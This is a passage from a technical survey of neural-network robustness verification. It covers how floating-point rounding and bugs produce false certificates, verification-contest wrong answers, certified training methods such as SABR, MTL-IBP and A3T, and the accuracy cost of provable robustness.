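In the top row, the 1 is lost to rounding because the other number is so large, and the network outputs the wrong class. A verifier based on exact real-number arithmetic would certify the prediction in every row.

Such large terms are unusual, and rounding normally shifts a network's scores by far less. But users often can't control the order of addition. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that parallel hardware may add the same terms in a different order from run to run, so one network can give several outputs for the same input. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network's outputs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness.

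### Which verifiers researchers have misled

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they can prove an input robust even when its smallest margin is barely above zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this weakness in MIPVerify, the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. From each dataset, they chose 32 images that the verifier had proved robust. They then darkened each image until the proof was about to fail and searched for a permitted change that would alter the prediction in practice.

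The search covered five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers in PyTorch, a software library. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, it found an error that MIPVerify had ruled out. It succeeded in half of the cases with Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, and in about a fifth of the cases with the other four methods.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds kept it from certifying these borderline cases. Jia and Rinard could still make it issue a wrong certificate when they designed the network as well as the input.

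Zombori and colleagues (2021) also exploited numerical errors, but in the verifier's own calculations. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack targeted the solver that some complete verifiers use to search combinations of yes-or-no choices. Verifiers that propagate bounds soundly do not have this weakness.

The attack by Szász and colleagues works even if the verifier makes no numerical error. They built networks that respond to features of the computer they run on, such as the precision and the order of operations. A verifier can correctly prove that such a network is robust in exact arithmetic, while the deployed version misclassifies most inputs in the environment the attacker targeted. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attacker must supply the network and know enough about where it will run.

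### Lipschitz certificates under rounding

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) investigated whether a looser kind of certificate has enough slack to remain valid despite rounding errors. A Lipschitz certificate uses an upper limit, L, on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. It certifies an input if the margin exceeds L·ε. In the example network with w = 2, L is 2 and the margin at x = 0 is 1, so the certificate covers any ε below 0.5, although the network is actually robust for any ε below 1.2.

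Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, who had a machine-checked proof that its certificates are correct for networks that compute exactly. The certifier works with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. Murray still found false certificates for three image classifiers running in single precision, but the perturbation limits were tiny, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

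Murray then searched for false certificates on ordinary test images, using the standard limits on straight-line distance. Fashion MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | ε | False certificates found, original weights | False certificates found, altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

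The percentages are shares of the certified images. For the last column, Murray altered the weights so that the networks behaved almost identically in exact arithmetic but had much larger rounding errors, about a million times larger on MNIST. Natural accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. It could not detect the problem because it does not check how the network rounds. All these counts, including the zeros, are lower limits, because Murray searched with PGD, which can miss counterexamples.

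### Bugs and wrong answers in the verification contest

Rounding is mostly a risk for borderline certificates, but a bug can affect any network that uses the faulty code. For instance, SoundnessBench exposed a fault in average pooling that caused two leading verifiers to issue false proofs.

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest, do not know the right answers to most of its problems in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and reject the proof if the counterexample is valid. They therefore don't penalise a false proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

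*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with seven teams. One tool reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers, but these proofs later turned out to be unsound. In the 2026 contest, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a vision-transformer set from 2023, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample. ACT may handle these networks better, but the contest results cannot confirm that its extra proofs are sound.

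Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples caused an error on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the answers twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples that narrowly missed the stated conditions:

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
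|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The other two tools, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no wrong answers under either rule. Each tool's count of accepted proofs fell by exactly the number of wrong answers it gained, so the additional wrong answers were all claimed proofs. SobolBox isn't claimed to be sound, so its high count of wrong answers is less surprising.

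Some of the rejected proofs may still have been correct, because a tolerance can change the problem. The example network with w = 3.333333 is robust for ε = 1, and its smallest margin is 0.0000001, at x = 1. At x = 1.000001, just outside the region, the margin is about −0.000003. If the organisers allowed inputs to exceed the region by 10⁻⁶, they would count this point as a counterexample and reject a correct proof.

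For this reason, the 2026 contest required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers ran each one in a fixed software environment. If the network's output missed the condition for an error by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Using the same environment makes borderline decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also rounds, so it does not establish what the network would output in exact arithmetic.

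They list these wrong answers for the main track in 2026:

| Tool | Wrong answers | Problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on text classifiers, the rest on many sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 on other sets |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
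| SobolBox | 2 | Generative networks |
| CORA | 1 | Logic formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures combine false proofs with counterexamples that were invalid or missing, so they don't measure how often each tool issued a false certificate. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had no accepted counterexamples, which suggests that many of its 955 wrong answers were reports of counterexamples that it didn't document correctly. The winner had one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones. Five other tools, including Vibecheck (second place) and PyRAT (third place), had no wrong answers.

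### What the remedies remove and cost

With **outward rounding**, the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up whenever the computer cannot represent them exactly, so the interval still contains the exact result. But the interval may not contain the deployed network's result. If a verifier adds the four terms from the earlier example in the order of the third row, no step needs rounding and the interval contains only 0.5. A deployed network that adds them in the order of the top row gets −0.5.

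Szász and colleagues prove that intervals do contain the deployed result if the verifier knows which possible orders give the lowest and highest values. They argue that guarantees for deployed networks require much more computation than guarantees for exact ones. Outward rounding can also make the bounds too loose to be useful. Murray found that, in single precision, the allowance for rounding made GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier, lose most of its certificates on most of the tested networks.

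Exact arithmetic in the verifier avoids this looseness, but Jia and Rinard expect it to be too slow for most networks. The proofs would also apply only to networks that use exact arithmetic themselves, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supported it. A simpler approach is to prove robustness for ε = 0.1 and claim it only for ε = 0.09999. This margin may cover the rounding errors in an ordinary network, but it isn't guaranteed to, because unusual weights can magnify them.

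**Checkable proofs** guard against bugs in the verifier. The verifier records how it divided the region and why each piece has a positive margin, and a separate, simpler program checks the record, so users need to trust only the checker. Recording every piece takes time and storage, and a checker that assumes exact arithmetic still leaves the rounding problem unsolved. The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 contests describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

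**Formally verifying a certifier** rules out bugs in its program, provided the theorem describes the right behaviour. The false certificates that Murray found came from a certifier whose proof was correct but assumed that the network's arithmetic did not round. Formal verification suits Lipschitz certification because the program is small. But Tobler and colleagues' certifier uses exact fractions, which make computing L very slow for large networks.

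**Verifying the deployed implementation** accounts for the network's rounding directly. Murray's certifier requires the margin to exceed L·ε plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere in the region. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and takes milliseconds per input. Certified accuracy fell only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in double precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. The method currently covers fully connected ReLU networks on hardware that follows standard rounding rules. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

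Another option is to design the network's arithmetic so that every correct result is a multiple of some fixed step. If the computer's error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, and the network and the verifier compute the same values. This makes the network's weights and activations coarser, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about robust training for such networks. For ordinary networks, they recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover, since a faster convolution method or a lower-precision format can invalidate the guarantee.

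### Is a false certificate more likely than a missed attack?

For a network that its users trained themselves, rounding is a much smaller risk than a missed attack. PGD missed 11 to 43 per cent of the breakable images on the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified exactly. Murray's search found no false certificates at the standard limits for ordinary weights. It may have missed some, but rounding can reverse a prediction only where the margin is very small. The largest margin that rounding overcame in Jia and Rinard's tests was 0.00032, so errors of that size would not have invalidated a certificate with a guaranteed margin of 0.1 on the same networks.

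The risk from bugs is harder to estimate, because a bug can produce a false proof even for an input with a large error. A second verifier helps only if it uses different code; α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, for instance, had the same pooling fault. Attacking certified inputs is another useful check.

If the weights come from someone untrusted, rounding becomes a serious risk too. At least 7.9 per cent of the certificates for Murray's altered CIFAR-10 network were false, and the networks by Szász and colleagues can fail on most inputs despite a valid proof about their exact-arithmetic versions. Attack tests have an advantage over most certificates here, because a tester can run them on the deployed network, including its rounding. Even a simple accuracy test of the deployed network would show whether it misclassifies most of its inputs.

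## Can attacks and abstractions be combined in training?

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and an abstraction overestimates it, so a training loss that combines them can be closer to the worst-case loss than either one alone. The leading certified training methods for ReLU networks use such a loss. The combined loss is usually neither an upper nor a lower bound, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid, because a verifier checks the finished network however it was trained.

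### One estimate too low, the other too high

The idea is easiest to see in the example network with w = 4 if the loss is minus the margin. The lowest margin on the region is −0.2, at x = 1. An attack that ends at x = −1 finds a margin of 0.5, and IBP guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.7. The average of these two figures, −0.1, is closer to −0.2 than either one, and its negative sign correctly indicates an error.

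The average also gives a useful gradient. At x = −1 the attack loss doesn't depend on w, while the IBP loss has a gradient of 0.3 with respect to w, so the average has a gradient of 0.15. If only w is trainable and the learning rate is 1, five updates lower w to 3.25, and the network is then correct on the whole region.

If the attack instead reaches x = 1, it finds the true minimum of −0.2, and the average with IBP is −0.45. The same formula can therefore give a loss below or above the true worst case, depending on where the attack starts.

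### Attacks inside an abstraction

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, moves the attack from the input to the hidden layers. It trains the network in stages:

1. Train the whole network on adversarial inputs.
2. Freeze the first layer, and enclose everything it can output on the region in a simple shape.
3. Run PGD inside that shape to find the point that gives the highest loss after passing through the remaining layers.
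4. Train the remaining layers on that point.
5. Freeze the next layer and repeat from step 2, until no layers are left to train.

In the example network, the shape could be the slanted bands that DeepZ uses to bound the two ReLUs. With w = 4 and both ReLU outputs at the top of their bands, the margin is 0.15 − 0.35x. This falls steadily as x increases, without the flat stretch that stopped the ordinary attack, so PGD reaches x = 1 from any start and finds a margin of −0.2. Training on that point lowers w. In a deeper network, the attack may find a point that no real input produces, or miss the worst point in the shape.

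TAPS, introduced by Mao and colleagues in 2023, divides the network in two but trains both parts together:

1. Pass the region through the early layers with IBP, which gives a box of hidden values.
2. Run PGD inside that box to find the point with the highest loss after the later layers.
3. Pass the gradient at that point back through the later layers, then on to the limits of the box, so that training also changes the early layers.

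IBP makes the estimate too high in the early layers and PGD makes it too low in the later ones, so the errors partly cancel. De Palma describes the connection between the two sets of gradients as a refinement of COLT's approach. The example network is too shallow to benefit because only a weighted sum remains after its ReLUs, so PGD finds the worst corner of the box and returns −0.7, the same as IBP.

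### A small box around an attack point

SABR passes only a small part of the perturbation region through IBP. A setting α between 0 and 1 fixes the size of that part:

1. Run an attack to find x_adv.
2. Centre a box of radius αε on x_adv, moving the centre inwards if the box would extend beyond the region.
3. Pass the box through the network with IBP.
4. Update the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

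For the example network with α = 0.2, an attack that ends at x = −1 gives a box from −1 to −0.6. The right-hand ReLU is off throughout this box, so IBP returns a margin of 0.5, the same as the attack found. The gradient with respect to w is zero, and the failure at x = 1 remains. A box starting at −1 extends past x = 0.7, where w begins to affect the output, only if α exceeds 0.85.

The small box helps when the attack stops near the fault. PGD doesn't move from a start between 0 and 0.7, but with α = 0.2, the box around any start above 0.5 extends past 0.7, so the share of starts that lower w rises from 15 to 25 per cent. If the attack reaches x = 1, the box runs from 0.6 to 1 and IBP returns the true minimum of −0.2.

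### Mixing the two losses

In MTL-IBP, α sets the proportions of the two losses:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss.

CC-IBP mixes the margins in the same proportions and then computes the loss, while Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses:

(attack loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α.

De Palma and colleagues describe these three methods and SABR as expressive losses. An expressive loss equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, and rises continuously between them. The true worst-case loss lies somewhere in the same range, but α doesn't indicate where. With cross-entropy, α = 0.5 and w = 4, the example network has these losses:

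| Training loss | Attack ends at x = −1 | Attack ends at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| SABR | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| CC-IBP | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| IBP alone | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| True worst case | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The three mixed losses are too low in the first column and too high in the second.

The best α depends heavily on the size of the region. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 experiments, MTL-IBP used α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255. The IBP term has little weight for small regions, but it can still matter because the IBP loss is often far larger than the attack loss. At 2/255, the attack in these experiments searched a region 2.1 times as wide as the one to be certified, so the attack loss was not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

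The choice of formula matters more in deep networks, where IBP losses can be enormous. Suppose the attack loss is 1 and the IBP loss is 10¹⁰. With α = 0.1, the combined loss is about a billion under MTL-IBP and 10 under Exp-IBP. Reducing α to 10⁻⁹ lowers the MTL-IBP loss to about 11, but the IBP term then has almost no effect once training has reduced the IBP loss to 10. De Palma and colleagues tuned both methods to make PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, certifiable with IBP at ε = 8/255. Exp-IBP reached almost 20 per cent certified accuracy on validation images, while MTL-IBP stayed near zero. The two methods behave similarly on the shallower networks common in certified training.

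### Searching some text changes and enclosing others

The methods can be combined in another way for text, because some changes suit an abstraction and others don't. Replacing a letter leaves the others in place, but deleting the first letter moves all the later ones, so a box for each position would also have to allow for the next position's letter.

A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training) accordingly divides the permitted changes between the two approaches, which its developers, Zhang and colleagues, named augmentation and abstraction. They first define a small language for describing changes. Each transformation has a pattern that selects pieces of text, a rule for replacing them, and a maximum number of uses. No two changes may overlap. For "This house is nice", allowing at most one swap of adjacent vowels and at most one synonym for "nice" ("enjoyable" or "pleasant") gives six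 versions, including the original and "This huose is pleasant".

For each training text, A3T then works as follows:

1. Divide the transformations into a searched set and an abstracted set. The researchers do this by hand before training.
2. Search the first set for altered texts with a high loss, and keep the two worst.
3. Around each of these, build a shape that contains every version the abstracted set allows.
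4. Pass each shape through the network as intervals, and take the higher of the two losses.
5. Mix this loss with the loss on the original text, giving it more weight as training progresses.

The abstraction in step 3 generalises the one that Huang and colleagues used for letter substitutions. If a text is a vector x and two substitutions add d₁ and d₂ to it, making both gives x + d₁ + d₂, which lies outside the shape spanned by x, x + d₁ and x + d₂. A3T therefore doubles each change when two are allowed. The midpoint of x + 2d₁ and x + 2d₂ is x + d₁ + d₂, so the enlarged shape contains the combined change, and A3T has to list only the single changes. The method requires changes that preserve the text's length and a network whose first layer is affine, which rules out recurrent networks.

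### Why A3T's loss can err in either direction

Step 2 can make the training loss lower than the true worst-case loss, and step 3 can make it higher. Suppose three letter swaps on their own give losses of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and adding the worst substitution to each raises these to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. A3T keeps the first two swaps and discards the third, even though the third leads to the true worst-case loss of 0.9. If the intervals around the first two give losses of 0.8 and 0.7, the training loss is 0.8, which is too low. If looser intervals give a loss of 1.1, the training loss is too high.

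The search in step 2 ranks the swaps before the substitutions are added, so even an exhaustive search doesn't remove the first error. A guaranteed upper bound would need a shape around every text the search could reach.

### A3T's results

Zhang and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on AG News and on SST2, the two-class version of the film-review task. One group of networks read letters and another read words. A3T handled the transformations like this:

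| Level | Searched | Abstracted |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Swap two neighbours, delete a letter, insert a neighbouring key | Replace a letter with a neighbouring key |
| Words | Delete one of five common words such as "the", duplicate a word | Replace a word with its closest synonym |

They compared two versions of A3T with ordinary training, training on random changes, and training on changes found by HotFlip, the gradient-based text attack. One version of A3T also used HotFlip for its searched set, while the other tried every change in that set. The figures below are exhaustive accuracies:

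| Task and permitted changes | Ordinary | Random | HotFlip | A3T with HotFlip | A3T with full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News letters: swap, replace | 60.1% | 68.2% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| AG News letters: delete, replace | 62.5% | 69.4% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| AG News letters: insert, replace | 59.0% | 69.7% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| SST2 words: delete, synonym | 64.4% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
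| SST2 words: duplicate, synonym | 47.9% | 49.7% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| SST2 words: delete, duplicate, synonym | 42.4% | 46.2% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 59.8% |
| SST2 letters: swap, replace | 23.0% | 28.2% | 34.8% | 35.2% | 38.7% |
| SST2 letters: delete, replace | 25.8% | 29.3% | 38.0% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| SST2 letters: insert, replace | 24.4% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 44.7% | 55.2% |

The paper reports 48.7 per cent for A3T with full search on SST2 swaps and replacements, but the gain listed beside it and the paper's overall averages both imply 38.7 per cent. Each transformation could occur up to twice, except on SST2 letters, where it could occur only once. On AG News, changes could affect only the first 30 or 35 letters, which kept exhaustive testing feasible.

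A3T with full search was the most robust of the five methods in every row, beating HotFlip training by an average of 6.7 points. When A3T used HotFlip as its search, it was less robust than HotFlip training in one row, where SST2 letters could be deleted and replaced. Part of A3T's advantage with full search therefore comes from the more thorough search, which becomes impractical as the searched set grows.

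Choosing by accuracy under the HotFlip attack would have favoured HotFlip training over A3T with full search, since HotFlip training scored higher in all three SST2 letter tests. For insertions and replacements, it scored 70.4 per cent and A3T scored 65.0 per cent, although A3T's exhaustive accuracy was almost 22 points higher.

A3T can be compared with abstraction alone only on swaps and replacements, because these preserve length. On AG News, abstraction alone reached 86.9 per cent exhaustive accuracy, about the same as A3T. On SST2 it reached 47.0 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues call much lower than A3T's result, but which is higher than A3T's corrected figure of 38.7 per cent. A3T had clearly better natural accuracy on SST2, at 70.2 per cent compared with 58.8. These two tests suggest that the combination can preserve more natural accuracy than abstraction alone, but they don't show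 that it is more robust. The combination also handles insertions and deletions, which the abstraction can't represent.

A3T lost less robustness than the other methods as testing allowed more changes, though sometimes only slightly less. The team trained a word network with up to two duplications and two synonyms. As the number of duplications allowed in testing rose from one to four, exhaustive accuracy fell by 11.4 points for A3T with full search, 17.4 for A3T with HotFlip search, and at least 17.5 for each of the other methods.

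### Certified training as protection against attacks

Interval bounds can also improve accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues noticed that networks trained with more PGD steps had lower IBP losses, even though their training didn't target those losses. They then tested whether reducing the IBP loss directly would make networks trained on one-step attacks more robust.

ForwAbs is a simpler penalty, tried alongside the expressive losses. It takes the width of the input region and multiplies it by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, ignoring the ReLUs. For the example network, the final width is 1 + 2w. The gradient of this width in w is 2 no matter where the attack ends, so the penalty lowers w even when the attack goes the wrong way. Computing it takes one pass through the network, about half the computation of IBP.

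On CIFAR-10, training PreActResNet18 on FGSM examples led to catastrophic overfitting at both ε = 8/255 and ε = 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs prevented it. When added to training with N-FGSM, the one-step attack that starts from a wider box, all three methods gave higher AutoAttack accuracy at 24/255 than five-step PGD training and took less time. At 12/255, the same settings greatly reduced robustness.

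With a seven-layer network and 160 passes through the data, the average AutoAttack accuracies were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
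| IBP, no attack | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

IBP beat ten-step PGD at 24/255 on CIFAR-10 without using any attack in training. Its lead at 16/255 was within the uncertainty of five runs. At 8/255, the usual benchmark perturbation size, it was almost 11 points behind. The combined methods also failed to beat PGD on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, adding MTL-IBP to N-FGSM caused overfitting at 12/255 that did not occur with N-FGSM alone.

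The gains at 24/255 have limited practical value. The scores are not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes, and changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people. De Palma and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning for AutoAttack accuracy considerably reduced natural accuracy. The stronger result is that bounds can stabilise training on one-step attacks, although the weight on the bounds must suit the dataset, network and ε.

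### Learning from an adversarially trained network

De Palma tried to improve the accuracy of certified networks through knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. The teachers were adversarially trained networks. The student's loss was the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between its features and the teacher's, where features are the values that enter a network's last layer.

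For each feature, the method forms an interval around the student's value on the attacked image by going a fraction α of the way from that value to the student's lower and upper IBP limits. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther end of this interval. If the student's value is 0.6, its IBP limits are 0 and 2, and α is 0.5, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3. A teacher's value of 0.7 then gives a penalty of 0.6² = 0.36. Training with this penalty brings the student's features closer to the teacher's and narrows the student's bounds.

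These are averages over six runs. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet64 is a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet:

| Dataset and ε | Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| | With teacher | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
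| | With teacher | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| | With teacher | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |
| | With teacher | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

Every average improved, but at 8/255 only the gain in natural accuracy was larger than the variation between runs. In one CIFAR-10 run at 2/255, natural accuracy was 88.23 per cent for the teacher and 81.55 per cent for the student, while the verifier certified 1.2 per cent of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4 per cent for the student. Distillation therefore recovered only a small part of the natural accuracy that certified training loses.

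The teacher had to be robust. An ordinarily trained teacher raised the student's natural accuracy by a similar amount, but lowered certified accuracy to 62.52 per cent, below the 63.50 per cent of CC-IBP alone in a single run. But on TinyImageNet, a PreActResNet18 teacher was more accurate and more robust than the usual seven-layer one, and its student still scored lower on both natural and certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that training this teacher for longer might help.

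De Palma chose the settings using the same images used to compute the reported scores, as is common in this literature. The baselines had the same advantage, but a gain of about one point in certified accuracy could be smaller on new images.

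## What do proofs cost in accuracy, computing time and scale?

Networks trained so that a verifier can prove them robust make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than networks trained without that aim. The best certified training method lowers natural accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but by 37 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Proofs also take far more computing time than attacks, and how far they scale depends on more than network size.

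### Accuracy with and without proofs

For their benchmark, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method. Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent:

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50 / – | 99.50 / – | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
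| PGD | 99.47 / ≈0 | 99.43 / ≈0 | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The zeros for PGD mean that the verifier found no proofs for ten images in the time allowed, not that the networks are fragile.

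At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network's natural accuracy is 24 points below the PGD network's, but its robustness is about the same. The PGD network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 35.93 per cent, so its true robust accuracy is at most about half a point above the 35.41 per cent proved for MTL-IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the MTL-IBP network is certainly more robust on these test images, because its certified accuracy of 93.90 per cent exceeds the PGD network's 93.83 per cent accuracy under attack.

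Better adversarial training changes this comparison. EDAC, a newer adversarial method, reached 42.48 per cent attack accuracy at ε = 8/255 with the same architecture. The record at that ε is above 75 per cent, set by a much larger network trained with extra data.

### Why MNIST loses so little

Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in both datasets. An ε of 0.3 is about 80 per cent of the largest value that MNIST's class separation allows, while 8/255 is about 30 per cent of the limit for CIFAR-10. These measurements don't support the idea that CIFAR-10 is harder because its classes lie closer together.

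A likelier reason is that most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can remove most of the perturbation at the start. Consider this function of a pixel value x:

t(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU((x − 0.3)/0.4)).

The thresholding function t turns every value up to 0.3 into 0 and every value from 0.7 upwards into 1. With ε = 0.3, a black background pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white stroke can fade to 0.7, but t restores both to their original values. IBP computes this step exactly, so the intervals for these pixels have zero width after t, and later layers have nothing to widen. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes remain uncertain. In a photograph, small differences in brightness carry much of the information, and a threshold like this would destroy it.

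A CIFAR-10 network has to carry the perturbation through its layers. Increasing ε from 2/255 to 8/255 makes every interval at the output of the first affine layer four times as wide. To keep the lower bound on the margin positive, training has to reduce the weights, switch units off or avoid features in which positive and negative contributions cancel.

At small ε, developers can relax these demands and rely more on a strong verifier. Mao and colleagues found that on both datasets, the networks with the loosest IBP bounds had the highest certified accuracy at the smaller ε. This did not hold at the larger ε, where carelessly loosening the bounds could reduce certified accuracy.

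They also counted how many units were active on unchanged images. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more units active at ε = 0.3 than at ε = 0.1, which helped them preserve natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more units active at the larger ε, but none of the certified training methods did. Networks trained with those methods may therefore have too few active units at the larger ε, where the task requires more.

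Adversarial training with PGD, which requires no proof, lowers natural accuracy from 91.27 to 78.71 per cent at 8/255. About a third of the 37-point loss therefore occurs even without the proof requirement.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each cell of the table describes one network, and other settings would have given a different balance between natural and certified accuracy. In MTL-IBP, for instance, giving the IBP loss more weight usually raises certified accuracy and lowers natural accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing methods at a single setting is misleading, especially when developers chose that setting for certified accuracy alone.

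They compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both natural and certified accuracy and better on one. In the table's column for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP on both measures, so IBP is not on the front. If one network has 85 per cent natural and 60 per cent certified accuracy, and another has 83 and 66, both can be on the front, and the choice between them depends on the application.

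The team searched for each method's front automatically, running 100 trials from each of three random seeds. The search adjusted all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the gradual start, the ε used in training and the weights of the losses. It used IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to verify the networks, because running a complete verifier on every one would have taken too long. The team then ran α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, on a selection of the best networks.

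The older methods performed better than their published results. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of natural accuracy over the best earlier figure. Much of the improvement for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary. Among the newer methods, SABR gained more than one point in both natural and certified accuracy at 2/255, and MTL-IBP gained about two points on TinyImageNet. In both settings, SABR generally had higher natural accuracy and MTL-IBP had higher certified accuracy.

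At 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the combined front, including plain IBP. Certified accuracy at this ε has barely moved for years:

| Year | Network | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP, by Gowal and colleagues | 32.04% |
| 2021 | IBP, by Shi and colleagues | 34.97% |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, by Mao and colleagues | 35.41% |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, from the verification contest | 35.49% |

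Natural accuracy has improved more over the last three rows, from 48.94 to 57.19 per cent, but a network that misclassifies 43 per cent of ordinary photographs is still a poor choice for most uses.

Mao and colleagues had already found that careful training shrinks the apparent lead of new methods. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's published certified error (the share of images without a certificate) was 8 per cent above that of the best recent methods. Retraining under common conditions reduced this difference to 2.5 per cent.

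### Scores inflated by tuning on the test set

Many published scores are also too high because researchers choose their settings on the same test images they use for the final score. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments so that others could compare the results. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing settings on a random fifth of the training images and using the test images only for the final score.

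The resulting fronts were always worse than those tuned on the test set. Part of the difference may be because holding out images left fewer for training, but the team still concludes that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these networks perform on new images.

### How much depends on the random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order in which training processes the data. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each once it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image.

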